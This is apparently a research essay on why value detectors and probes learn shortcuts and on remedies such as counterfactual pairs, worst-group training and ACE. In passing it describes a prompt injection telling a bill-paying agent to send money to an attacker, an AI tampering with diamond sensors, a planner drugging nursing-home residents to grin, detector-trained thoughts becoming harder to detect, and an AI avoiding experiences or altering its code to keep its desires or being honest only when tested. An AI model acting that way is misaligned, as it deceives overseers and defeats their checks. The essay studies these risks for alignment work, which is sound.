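Most of these experiments fine-tuned the whole language model, whereas training a value detector leaves the world-model it reads unchanged. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) tests counterfactual pairs on linear probes. The probes detect prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in an email or web page for an AI agent to follow. For example, an agent paying a bill might read a file containing an instruction to send money to the attacker.

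Researchers usually train such a probe on conversations that contain an attack. The moments just after the agent has read the injected text are positive examples, and all other moments are negative ones. Kale and Vishwanath showed that a classifier can pass the usual test using only position in the conversation and text length. Without the model's activations, it had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

The remedy was to add two kinds of matched negative examples to the training data. A clean twin is the same moment in the same task, without the injection. A look-alike has the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice. The table gives the median share of harmless cases that the probes flagged, for six open models.

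| Training data | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| With clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| With look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| With both | 16% | 9% | 26% |

Each kind of example mainly removed the shortcut it was designed for. Clean twins hardly reduced false alarms on look-alikes, because a twin has no injected block, so the block's formatting remained a perfect cue. The last column is more encouraging. With both remedies together, false alarms fell from 85% to 26% on ordinary requests to a human reader, such as to bring a laptop to a workshop. These requests were not in any probe's training data, so the combination also helped with a cue that neither remedy was designed to remove.

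Kale and Vishwanath's final probe, which was also trained on attacks without the special formatting, still flagged a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. In applications not seen in training, it raised even fewer false alarms but flagged only 58% of the unformatted attacks, compared with 95% for a standard probe. It still ranked those attacks above their clean twins better than the standard probe did, so it missed them mostly because all its scores were lower in those applications.

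Pairs may also reduce the number of examples a probe needs. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) looked for where a language model stores a digit and reports that a probe built from minimal pairs, using only a quarter of the training templates, read the digit with a score of 0.87 to 0.92.

The honesty probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions show how much the value of a counterfactual pair depends on what is edited. Their training examples are nearly perfect pairs because only the instruction differs, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes of its own set. But this means the examples can be relied on to teach only the instruction. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) states the general rule that controlling what differs within a contrast specifies the feature to be learned. The mixed training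 on allies and rivals worked because truthfulness varied while the listener's role no longer predicted it.

### Edits by machine

Paying people to spend five minutes on each edit is affordable for a few thousand film reviews, but Byrnes's proposal would need edits for many values and a great deal of video. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) compared human edits for sexism and hate speech with edits by three language models. Human edits were the best training data, with ChatGPT's a close second. ChatGPT failed to flip the label in 14% of the sexism edits and 42% of the hate-speech edits that the researchers checked. One of the weaker models changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "Men are less willing to take risks than women", which is still sexist.

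Language models have improved greatly since then and would probably make far fewer such mistakes. The size of the edits may matter more, because a detector could learn any of the additional changes. In the sexism data, people changed 2.4 words or parts of words on average, while ChatGPT changed 11.6.

Small edits aren't always better, though. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated looser rewrites of film reviews, which in some settings worked better than minimal edits written by humans. *CoBA* (2025) also goes beyond minimal edits so that it can counter several biases at once. This fits what Huang and colleagues found about variety. Looser edits add more new material than minimal ones but isolate the concept less well.

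Later work uses language models to look for the cues as well. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) first finds the two-word phrases most strongly tied to a label. A language model then rewrites the other sentence in the pair so that the opposite label applies while the phrase stays, and several models check the result. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes superficial patterns that might serve as shortcuts, along with a small program to detect each one. The method then uses edited texts to test whether the classifier depends on the pattern. This partly answers the objection that nobody can list all the cues, at least for cues that a short program can recognize, such as sunlight but perhaps not a patronizing tone.

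*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) applies counterfactual pairs to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and so do much the same job as Byrnes's frozen assessors. A language model creates each pair by improving a bad answer or worsening a good one in a single respect, such as accuracy. The paper acknowledges that these edits may accidentally change other things. For example, better answers might also tend to be longer. It therefore adds pairs in which two answers to one question are placed under a different question, to which both are irrelevant. The reward model is trained to treat these pairs as ties, so that it doesn't reward any superficial difference between the answers.

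Ties would also help when editing leaves traces that a model can detect. BERT could tell Kaushik and colleagues' revised reviews from the originals 77.3% of the time. This did little harm because half of the revisions were positive and half were negative. But suppose an engineer collects 500 real videos of kind acts and has an AI generate an unkind version of each. Only the unkind videos are artificial, so a detector of artificial video would classify all 1,000 correctly. To prevent this, she would have to generate kind versions of real unkind acts too, and preferably also some edits that don't change the label, such as having a nurse use her other hand.

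Editing pictures is harder than editing text. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that programs that edit images from written instructions follow correlations in their training data, so even small edits can change things nobody asked for. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of methods that change a person's apparent gender along with their hair color, because the two are correlated in the photographs, and proposes a way to separate such changes. If kind people usually smile in an image editor's training data, the editor would be likely to remove the nurse's smile when instructed to make her unkind. Training on the resulting pair would then teach the detector to rely on smiles, which is the shortcut the pair was meant to remove.

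A useful counterfactual edit should be easy to see and change only one concept. Engineers can't ensure this by asking for the smallest possible change to the pixels. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that a tiny change that flips a classifier's answer can look like random noise.

### Changing an intention and nothing else

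A film review contains the opinion that the editor has to reverse, but an intention is usually not visible. Suppose two videos show a nurse giving the wrong dose, and she knows it is wrong in only one of them. If both stop before the patient reacts, they could be identical in every frame, and no detector could score them differently. The scenario has to include some sign that she knows, and that sign becomes a cue. It could be the word "knowingly" in a written scenario or a glance at the door in a video.

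Kaushik and colleagues told their workers to keep the edited version coherent and make no unnecessary changes, and these instructions also conflict here. A nurse who poisons a patient needs a motive and would probably hide the vial, and the patient would get worse. Adding these details introduces several new cues, but leaving them out produces a strange scene in which a pleasant nurse does something terrible for no reason, and a detector could learn to associate strangeness with unkindness.

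Even with film reviews, it was often unclear which words an edit had to change. When two workers revised the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only 42% for reviews of at most 50 tokens, and by 16% for the longest reviews. Moral scenarios leave more room for choice, and the crowdworkers who wrote moral and immoral versions of the same stories gave them different endings without being asked to.

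One way around this is to edit the circumstances and leave the behavior alone. Suppose the nurse reads the patient's chart, smiles and gives him 50 milligrams. In one version the chart says 50, and in the other it says 5. Her face, her words and the syringe are the same in both. A second pair, in which she gives 5 milligrams, makes it impossible to use the number on the chart:

| Chart | Dose given | Label |
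|---|---|---|
| 50 mg | 50 mg | Kind |
| 5 mg | 50 mg | Unkind |
| 5 mg | 5 mg | Kind |
| 50 mg | 5 mg | Unkind |

In the nurse scenario, neither the chart nor the dose predicts the label on its own. A linear probe needs a world-model that already represents the combination, in this case whether the dose matches the chart or whether the nurse is hurting the patient. The same was true in the infant study, where two people each comforted one thing and harmed another. This method also works well for honesty. For example, a man says that the key is in the drawer, and the editor changes the scenario so that he has just watched someone move it elsewhere, which makes his statement a lie.

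With only the four scenes, a detector could still be tracking compliance with instructions instead of kindness, because the kind nurse always does what the chart says. Compliance caused errors in nearly all the earlier honesty probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested. Separating it from kindness requires another pair of scenes in which the chart contains a dangerous mistake and the nurse knows it. In one scene she follows the chart, and in the other she ignores it.

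## Choosing varied scenarios and finding where detectors disagree

Engineers can also get conflict cases by collecting scenes from enough different sources that some show kind people scowling or swindlers smiling. This costs less than paying someone to rewrite each scenario, but conflict cases collected this way are usually rare, and rare examples can have little effect on what the detector learns.

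### A few conflict cases among many ordinary scenes

Training penalizes a shortcut for each conflict case it gets wrong, but it normally minimizes the average error, and 50 conflict cases among 1,000 scenes are only a twentieth of the cases in that average. Training also favors small weights, which gives an advantage to whichever feature is larger.

To see which side wins, take the earlier probe with the score paC + qbS, where a smile shifts the activations three times as far as kindness does (a = 1 and b = 3). Suppose half the scenes are kind and training minimizes

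average of (score − label)² + 0.1 × (p² + q²)

The second part is the penalty on large weights. The table shows the trained probe's score for a kind act without a smile. This score should be positive.

| Share of conflict cases in training | Score for a kind act without a smile |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.79 |
| 1% | −0.31 |
| 2% | −0.03 |
| 5% | +0.37 |
| 10% | +0.62 |

To get these acts right, the probe needs slightly more than 2% of its training scenes to be conflict cases. With a penalty three times as heavy, even 5% isn't enough. Collecting ten times as many scenes with the same mix doesn't change the result, which depends only on the share of conflict cases. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) analyzed linear classifiers more generally in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* and found that gradient descent can make them rely on a spurious feature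 even in tasks that look easy.

An older experiment with a video game is more encouraging. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded agents only for reaching the coin, but during training the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

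The researchers then trained new agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing it in more levels helped further. They didn't need to know whether the agents that ignored the coin had learned to head right or to head for the wall at the end, because a randomly placed coin conflicts with both.

Each agent has a part called the critic that learns to predict future reward, so the critic resembles a value detector more than the part that chooses the moves does. Langosco and colleagues tested the critic of an agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level. It gave much higher scores to scenes at the end of a level than to scenes elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference.

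The variation doesn't always have to cover every possibility. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a training level, and the agent then found coins anywhere in new levels. But more variation was needed in a maze game where a mouse has to find a piece of cheese, originally always in the top right corner. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a larger and larger area around that corner, the agent kept using location as a cue until the area was quite large.

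So the 2% from CoinRun is not a general rule. The agents normally trained on 100,000 levels, so 2% is still 2,000 levels. A computer can easily place 2,000 coins at random, but finding 2,000 videos of people being kind without smiling would take a lot of work.

### Training on the worst group

Engineers who know the cue can make rare conflict cases count for more. They sort the training scenes into groups, such as kind with a smile, kind without one, unkind with a smile and unkind without one. Then they train the detector to minimize

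the largest, over all groups, of the average error within the group

A smile-only detector has an average error of 5% in the example with 1,000 scenes, but its error is 100% in two of the four groups, which is the worst possible result under this objective.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Waterbirds pictures to test this method. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, had only 56 training pictures. After standard training, a network classified every training picture correctly, including those 56. It also classified 97.3% of new pictures correctly, but only 60.0% of those in the worst group. It had evidently fitted the rare training pictures without learning a rule that worked on others like them. Once a network classifies all its conflict cases correctly, training on them no longer reduces its reliance on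 the shortcut.

Changing the objective therefore did little by itself in two of the three tasks. A network that fits all of its training data already has almost no error on any group in that data. Worst-group training worked well only when the researchers also kept the network from fitting the data perfectly, by stopping training early or penalizing large weights heavily. On the birds, the heavy penalty lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.3% with ordinary training but raised it to 84.6% with worst-group training.

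The table gives each method's worst-group accuracy after tuning. The middle method shows the network examples from every group equally often.

| Task | Cue | Standard training | Equal sampling of groups | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | Background | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair color | Gender | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Natural language inference | Negation | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

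These are large gains, while average accuracy fell by one to four points. But for the birds, the researchers tuned every method on a separate set of pictures in which each type of bird appeared equally often on each background. They note that tuning would be harder and noisier with a set as skewed as the training data, which is what an engineer would usually have.

Worst-group training also requires someone to label the cue in every training example, though a rough idea of the cue may be enough. For the hair-color task, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person was wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant properties, such as smiling. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they used gender and 37.8% with standard training. But each additional yes-or-no property doubles the number of groups. Those five properties and the label made 64 groups, and ten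 properties and a label would make 2,048, most of which would be empty in a collection of a few thousand scenes.

### Failures hidden by an average

If nobody knows the cue, engineers can still test the detector on scenes from a new source, usually by measuring its average accuracy there. Models that do better on familiar data tend to do better on new data too, and researchers have often taken this to mean that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice.

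But an average can hide a shortcut on new data, just as it can on held-out data. If only a tenth of the new scenes are conflict cases, a detector that relies heavily on smiles can fail on most of them and still have a better average than an imperfect kindness detector.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in real datasets. For each dataset, they trained between 710 and 4,200 models and measured their accuracy on familiar data and on every example from a new source. They then used an algorithm to search for a large subset of the new examples on which the most accurate models on familiar data were the least accurate.

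Across chest X-ray models, the correlation between accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on images from a new hospital system was 0.86, but it was −0.60 on a subset containing 77% of the new images. For toxic comments, the task closest to a value detector's, the correlation was negative on a subset containing about half of the new comments. In a dataset of drawings and photographs of objects, the largest subset with a negative correlation contained only 6% of the images.

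A search through so many possible subsets would probably find a correlation by chance, so the researchers used some of the models for the search and others to measure the correlation. The subset they found was not just a collection of the hardest examples, because the correlation was close to zero on the examples that models misclassified most often.

Salaudeen and colleagues attribute the reversals to shortcuts, which is the most plausible explanation, but their method doesn't identify the cue. In the X-rays, the subset differed from the full set in the patients' sex and race and in how many had medical devices, and any of these might be involved. Most datasets don't record such details. When the researchers had AI models describe what distinguished the subsets of ordinary pictures, the descriptions were inconsistent.

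Training 4,200 linear probes on one frozen world-model would take little compute, unlike training 4,200 image classifiers. An engineer could therefore run the same search on a kindness detector if people had labeled many scenes from the new source.

### Several readings of the same labels

None of these methods can remove a shortcut if the correlation in the labeled scenes is complete. Worst-group training then has no conflict cases to learn from, and more scenes from the same source would fit the shortcut equally well. It may also be unclear which rule is the shortcut. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether they wanted it to seek lines or yellow objects, and the training rewards fit both.

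Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher at Aligned AI, thinks an AI in this position should learn several interpretations of its labels rather than settle on one rule. When those interpretations classify a new situation differently, the AI should notice and ask a person which is right. He calls this way of extending a concept to new situations "concept extrapolation." The person's answer is more useful than an ordinary label because it can rule out an interpretation and so change how the AI classifies every similar case.

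Aligned AI built the HappyFaces benchmark to test part of this idea. In the labeled pictures, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written across it and every unsmiling face has "SAD". The algorithm also receives unlabeled pictures, some of which combine a smile with "SAD" or an unsmiling face with "HAPPY". It has to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word.

Two copies of a perfect word classifier would average 75% accuracy, since they would be right about every word and half of the expressions, so only a result above 75% suggests that an algorithm has separated the two features. Aligned AI reported 92.5% for its own method when 10% of the unlabeled pictures were conflict cases.

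But the labels fit more than two readings:

| Picture | Label | Expression | Word | Either one | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, "HAPPY" | Happy | Happy | Happy | Happy | Happy |
| No smile, "SAD" | Not happy | Not happy | Not happy | Not happy | Not happy |
| Smile, "SAD" | None | Happy | Not happy | Happy | Not happy |
| No smile, "HAPPY" | None | Not happy | Happy | Happy | Not happy |

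The benchmark tests only for the expression and the word, because its designers knew these were the two sensible readings. With values, the right reading could easily be a combination. Somebody might count an act as kind only if the person doing it means well and the act does some good. To tell all four readings apart, a person would have to label both of the bottom two pictures.

### How two detectors learn to disagree

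Two detectors trained on the same labels will probably learn the same shortcut. Engineers have to make the detectors differ without making either one worse on the labeled scenes, and they can use unlabeled scenes to do this.

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains a single network with two output layers, or heads, that must both reproduce the labels. On unlabeled examples, training also reduces the mutual information between the heads' predictions, a measure of how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. Independent answers are more likely to come from different features. Disagreement alone isn't enough, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to the other would be using the same feature.

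People then label a few of the examples on which the heads disagree most, and the engineer keeps the head that gets more of them right. In tests with complete correlation, DivDis did better with four of these labels than two methods of further training did with 128. A few labels are enough because choosing between two finished detectors takes much less information than training a new one.

Another method, D-BAT, which Matteo Pagliardini and colleagues introduced in 2022, rewards disagreement directly. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two detectors give to "kind", D-BAT minimizes the average over the unlabeled scenes of

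−log [p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂]

The part in brackets is the probability that the detectors disagree.

Both methods make a hidden assumption about how often the two readings really conflict. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, call this frequency the mix rate. D-BAT's penalty is zero only if the detectors disagree about every unlabeled scene. DivDis's penalty is zero only if they are independent, and two independent properties that each occur in half of the scenes conflict in

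0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of them

Suppose kindness and smiling conflict in 10% of the unlabeled scenes. A perfect kindness detector and a perfect smile detector then agree in the other 90%, which is far too often for either method. The penalty can fall only if at least one detector makes mistakes.

ACE, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, asks for disagreement on only some of the scenes. The engineer chooses a lower bound for the mix rate, and each round of training then works like this:

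1. Both detectors score a batch of labeled scenes and a batch of unlabeled ones.
2. For each unlabeled scene, the algorithm calculates the probability that the first detector would answer "kind" and the second "not kind", which is p₁(1 − p₂), and the probability of the reverse, (1 − p₁)p₂.
3. It picks the k scenes with the highest probability of each pattern. With 64 unlabeled scenes and a lower bound of 10%, k is 3.
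4. It adjusts both detectors to fit the labels and to disagree more confidently about the scenes it picked. It leaves the other unlabeled scenes alone.

Apart from some weighting, the quantity that training minimizes is

error on the labels
− (1/k) × sum of log [p₁(1 − p₂)] over the k scenes picked for "kind, not kind"
− (1/k) × sum of log [(1 − p₁)p₂] over the k scenes picked for "not kind, kind"

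Suppose the detectors give one scene probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 of being kind, and another scene 0.9 and 0.8. The probability of "kind, not kind" is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for the first scene and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the second, so ACE would pick the first. Training then moves 0.7 toward 1 and 0.4 toward 0, which turns a slight difference between the detectors into a clear one. The detectors can still agree about scenes where the readings don't conflict. Daniels and colleagues prove that a perfect pair of detectors gets no penalty if each pattern of disagreement is at least as common as the engineer assumed.

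Confident answers also move the boundary between "kind" and "not kind" away from places where many scenes lie close together. This helps if human concepts correspond to well-separated clusters, an assumption the researchers support by citing the natural abstraction hypothesis.

### Results for ACE

Daniels and colleagues compared the three methods on six datasets with complete correlation, varying the mix rate of the unlabeled data from 10% to 100%. One dataset consisted of points on a grid, and two consisted of digits attached to pictures of clothes or vehicles. The other three were versions of the bird, hair-color and language tasks with no labeled conflict cases.

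Each method did best where its assumption held. DivDis peaked at a mix rate of 50% and D-BAT at 100%. ACE with a lower bound of 10% beat the others at a mix rate of 10% but became less accurate as the mix rate rose. With a lower bound of 50%, ACE did best at mix rates of 50% and above and poorly below that. So an engineer who uses ACE needs a rough idea of how often the readings conflict before knowing what they are.

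The researchers propose finding the bound by training with a range of bounds and comparing the losses on held-out data. The losses should be similar until the bound exceeds the true mix rate, then rise. This worked very well on the artificial pictures and moderately well on the realistic ones, though the researchers used information about the correct answers to choose the cutoff for what counted as a rise.

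The lowest mix rates matter most for value detectors. In the earlier example, smiles and kindness conflict in 5% of the 1,000 scenes, which is below every mix rate in these tests. A presenter who appears in a few dozen clips would produce even fewer conflicts.

The researchers also tried the original bird pictures, in which 5% of the labeled examples are conflict cases. The table gives one detector's average and worst-group accuracy on birds, and the other detector's average accuracy on backgrounds.

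| Method | Birds | Backgrounds | Birds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, bound of 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, bound of 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

ACE was much better than DivDis at finding the second reading. Its lead in the last column is small compared with the standard deviation of 8 points across DivDis runs. Both methods scored far below the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues got with worst-group training on the same dataset, so engineers who already know the cue should use that knowledge.

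The test closest to a safety problem involved faked measurements. In one dataset, an AI guards a diamond and can sometimes tamper with the sensors that watch it. In the trusted examples the sensors are always right, so "the diamond is there" and "every sensor detects the diamond" are completely correlated. ACE's AUROC for telling real successes from faked ones was within 0.01 of the best existing method's. On a second dataset, made of short stories, the existing method had a clearer lead, though ACE easily beat the simpler baselines. The existing method learns from cases in which the sensors give conflicting readings, but ACE doesn't need such cases, so it might still work on an AI whose tampering never fails.

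An earlier version of ACE could also learn what to pursue in the game CoinRun. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) first trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward. From images of these levels, ACE produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end of the level. A person can choose between them by looking at two pictures, and the agent then trains on the chosen function. The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 new levels.

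| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Pursues the average of both reward functions | 65.4% |
| Pursues the one a person chose | 71.7% |

The best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, despite the paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation". Some of those misses may be ordinary failures to get past enemies and obstacles. The agent in the third row had no human help, but it did better than the standard agent just by giving weight to both readings.

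Aligned AI has a commercial interest in these results. Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who worked on both studies, are at the company, which partly funded the 2025 study. A patent on ACE is pending. The 2025 study reports its method's weaknesses in some detail. For example, the detectors may learn to disagree about something irrelevant. Two detectors could both respond to smiles in the labeled scenes and differ only in how they treat indoor lighting in the unlabeled ones. The researchers also used the correct answers for the test data to decide which detector stood for which concept, so most of their results don't test the step of asking people.

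### More than two readings

Daniels and colleagues trained only two detectors at a time, but scenes of kindness contain far more than two features that could fit the labels. With F detectors that each answer yes or no, a scene can produce 2^F patterns of answers. The detectors agree in two of these, all yes and all no, which leaves

2^F − 2

patterns of disagreement. Two detectors have 2 such patterns, three have 6, and ten have 1,022.

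ACE's main version treats each pattern separately and needs at least one scene for each. With ten detectors and a lower bound of 50%, a batch would need 2,044 unlabeled scenes, while the experiments used 64. A pooled version avoids this by picking the most disputed scenes regardless of pattern, but it could concentrate on a few easy disagreements and fail to separate other readings. DivDis compares detectors two at a time, so the number of comparisons grows more slowly, and ten detectors make only 45 pairs. Lee and colleagues trained 20 heads at once, though on points in a plane.

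If each answer ruled out half of the remaining readings, only four answers from people would be needed to choose among ten, assuming one of the ten is correct. But if combinations such as "smiling and helpful" also count as readings, each of the 1,022 unlabeled patterns could be either kind or unkind, and 2^1,022 rules would fit the labels. A list of ten could easily omit the right one.

The unlabeled scenes set a stricter limit. Lee and colleagues treat two rules f and g as the same if

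f(x) = g(x) for every unlabeled example x

because no method of this kind can tell them apart. If everyone who is kind in the unlabeled videos also smiles, and nobody else does, the detectors have nothing to disagree about. The engineer therefore needs varied scenes after all, although nobody has to label most of them. That suits the labeled-video proposal fairly well, since an AI can watch far more video than people could ever mark.

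Even so, the videos would have to include situations in which the readings give different answers. A million more unlabeled pictures from Yudkowsky's ancient Greeks would not have helped, because none would have shown a patient on life support. People may also find the disputed cases hard to judge. Anyone can say whether a face is smiling, but people disagreed about the farmer's shot in the dark, so an algorithm that requested a label for that scene would get different answers from different people.

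## What a shortcut does when the detector steers the AI

The detectors described so far scored scenes that somebody had filmed, written or sampled. When a value detector steers an AI, the AI produces the plans that the detector scores and carries out the ones that score highest, so a low error rate on sampled scenes is much less reassuring.

### The plan with the highest score

Suppose a kindness detector scores 999 plans in every 1,000 correctly. The remaining plan triggers a cue very strongly without being kind. For example, the AI runs a nursing home, and the plan is to give the residents a drug that makes them grin all day. An engineer who samples plans at random will find that the detector misjudges 0.1% of them. But the AI chooses the best of the n plans it has thought of. If plans like the drug outscore all the others, the AI chooses one whenever the n plans include at least one of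 them. The chance of that is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Plans considered | Chance that the AI chooses a cue plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 32 | 3% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

Prasad and colleagues' system chose the best of 32 candidate corrections, and choosing among that many would be fairly safe here. A planner choosing among 10,000 options would almost certainly pick something like the drug. Testing might not reveal the problem, because a random sample of 1,000 plans has a 37% chance of including no cue plan, and a single error in 1,000 would look like noise.

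The cue plans don't have to outscore every ordinary plan. Suppose the ordinary plans are scored correctly, and their scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The cue plans are still one in 1,000 and aren't kind at all, but their scores average 3 with the same standard deviation.

| Plans that score above | Share that are cue plans |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4% |
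| 3 | 27% |
| 4 | 83% |
| 5 | 99% |

An engineer might tell the AI to accept only plans with extremely high scores, as a safety margin. In this example that would make things worse, because nearly all the plans that score above 5 do so because of the cue. This is a case of the optimizer's curse, in which choosing the option with the highest estimate selects for estimates that are too high.

These figures assume that the AI comes up with plans at random. A planner that improves its plans step by step could reach the highest scores after far fewer attempts. But the shortcut poses no danger if the cue and the value occur together in every plan the AI could carry out. That may be roughly true of a weak AI, which can make people smile only by pleasing them, but a more capable AI has other ways to make them smile.

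Byrnes expects trouble even if the detector has learned the concept its makers intended. He describes an AI's concept of human flourishing as a fuzzy bundle of associations, which no future would match perfectly. An extremely powerful AI looking for the best match might stop society from ever changing, because change would make the match worse. Or it might replace people with an endless, modified game of *The Sims*, which would match flourishing poorly, but perhaps better than anything the AI could achieve with real people. He adds that the outcome is hard to predict and might be fine.

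A detector's score might also change the thoughts that the detector reads. Byrnes discusses this risk in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quoting Yudkowsky's 2022 warning that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Some AI safety researchers therefore regard training on a model's internals as forbidden. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues instead that the method could be very helpful for safety and that it would be a mistake not to find out, though it leaves open whether developers should train their best models this way.

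Brain-like AI may have some protection here because its world-model learns from what it sees and hears, while reward mainly changes its desires. Reward is therefore less likely to change the world-model in ways that disguise a bad plan. This protection doesn't help in the nursing home example, where the AI can represent the drug accurately and still give it the top score.

### Other people's lies and its own

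Labeled videos show what other people do. Byrnes says he would congratulate somebody who told him their AI disliked being deceptive. If they said it disliked people being deceptive, he would want them to shut it off before it escaped and killed everyone. The second AI has a reason to control people so that they can't deceive each other, and it might lie to them if one lie prevented ten of theirs.

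He uses the term "first-person problem" for the task of turning labels on other people's behavior into motives about the AI's own behavior. The videos can't solve this problem because they never show the AI deceiving anybody. All the labels fit both "somebody is being deceptive" and "somebody on the screen is being deceptive." A detector that learned the second rule would not respond when the AI considers lying, but one that learned the first might, provided the AI represents its own lies in much the same way as other people's.

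Byrnes tentatively suggests that engineers might work out how the world-model represents the AI itself and use that to change its thoughts. He thinks they might also learn from human social instincts, which can turn "everyone in my friend group is wearing green lipstick" into a wish to wear it too.

Byrnes thinks that, at least for early systems, an AI with a special concern for its own conduct would be safer than one that cares only about how the world turns out. An AI that minds causing harm much more than it minds harm it had no part in would tend to do nothing when in doubt. He considers this distinction fairly robust in people. For example, someone who builds a robot that robs a bank won't convince anyone, including themselves, that only the robot did wrong.

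If the first-person problem has no solution, engineers would have to let the AI act and label its acts, which Byrnes calls scary. The acts might be dangerous, and people can only label the lies they notice. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 statements, including 100 lies, and people catch 60 of the lies. They label those 60 dishonest and the other 940 statements honest. A detector that flags only the lies people catch would match all 1,000 labels, while a detector that flags every lie and nothing else would match only 960. More labels of this kind would strengthen the wrong rule, as with the mislabeled tweets in African American English.

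An engineer could improve the labels by asking the AI about facts that she knows but the AI thinks she doesn't. However, an AI that learned to recognize such tests could be honest only during them. Byrnes hopes that an AI motivated both to be honest and to avoid getting caught might be good enough, though he still considers the method fraught.

### A frozen detector and a growing world-model

Freezing a detector fixes its weights, but the activations they multiply can still change. Suppose that when engineers freeze a kindness detector, kindness shifts the world-model's activations by 1 in one direction, and flattery shifts them by 1 in a perpendicular direction. The detector responds only to the first direction. As the AI learns more, both directions gradually rotate by 60 degrees, which moves flattery toward the detector's direction and kindness away from it. The detector's response to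 kindness falls from 1 to 0.5, and its response to flattery rises from 0 to 0.87.

The AI can still tell kindness from flattery as well as before, and its predictions may be just as good, so nothing in its ordinary learning would correct the detector. Prasad and colleagues avoided this problem by having their probes read a frozen copy of the original model. A brain-like AI could also keep an old copy of its world-model, but the copy wouldn't correctly interpret plans that depend on things the AI learned later.

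Byrnes first suggested that the AI might go back to watching labeled videos from time to time. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he explains why he is unhappy both with letting the detector keep learning from new labels and with stopping its learning. If it keeps learning, the AI will eventually encounter situations, such as those created by new technology, in which the labels no longer match what people intended. If it stops, changes in the world and in the AI's understanding will eventually change the meaning of what the detector learned. Keeping the AI away from new technology might not prevent this, because he thinks rigorous philosophical thinking could change its concepts just as severely. He leans toward continued learning, mainly because people already live that way.

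Continued learning also depends on the AI's cooperation. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes says he has never smoked because he doesn't want to acquire a desire for it. An AI could similarly avoid experiences that would change what it wants, or alter its own code. This might protect an AI that had learned kindness correctly from bad labels later, but one that had learned to want smiles would have a reason to avoid situations in which people would label cruelty accompanied by smiles as unkind. Byrnes regards such self-protection as a strong tendency with exceptions, since people often welcome changes in their desires as they get older.

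### Warning signs and caution

Byrnes is more hopeful about recognizing that a detector has reached an edge case, meaning a situation in which its concept no longer clearly applies. He suggests that a simple monitoring program could watch for several signs:

- A thought assessor's prediction has a wide range of uncertainty.
- Different assessors diverge in a new and unexpected way.
- The AI's expectation of reward keeps swinging between good and bad as it considers different aspects of one plan, somewhat like a person who feels torn.
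- The world-model settles on an interpretation that it considers very improbable, which suggests that the AI is confused.

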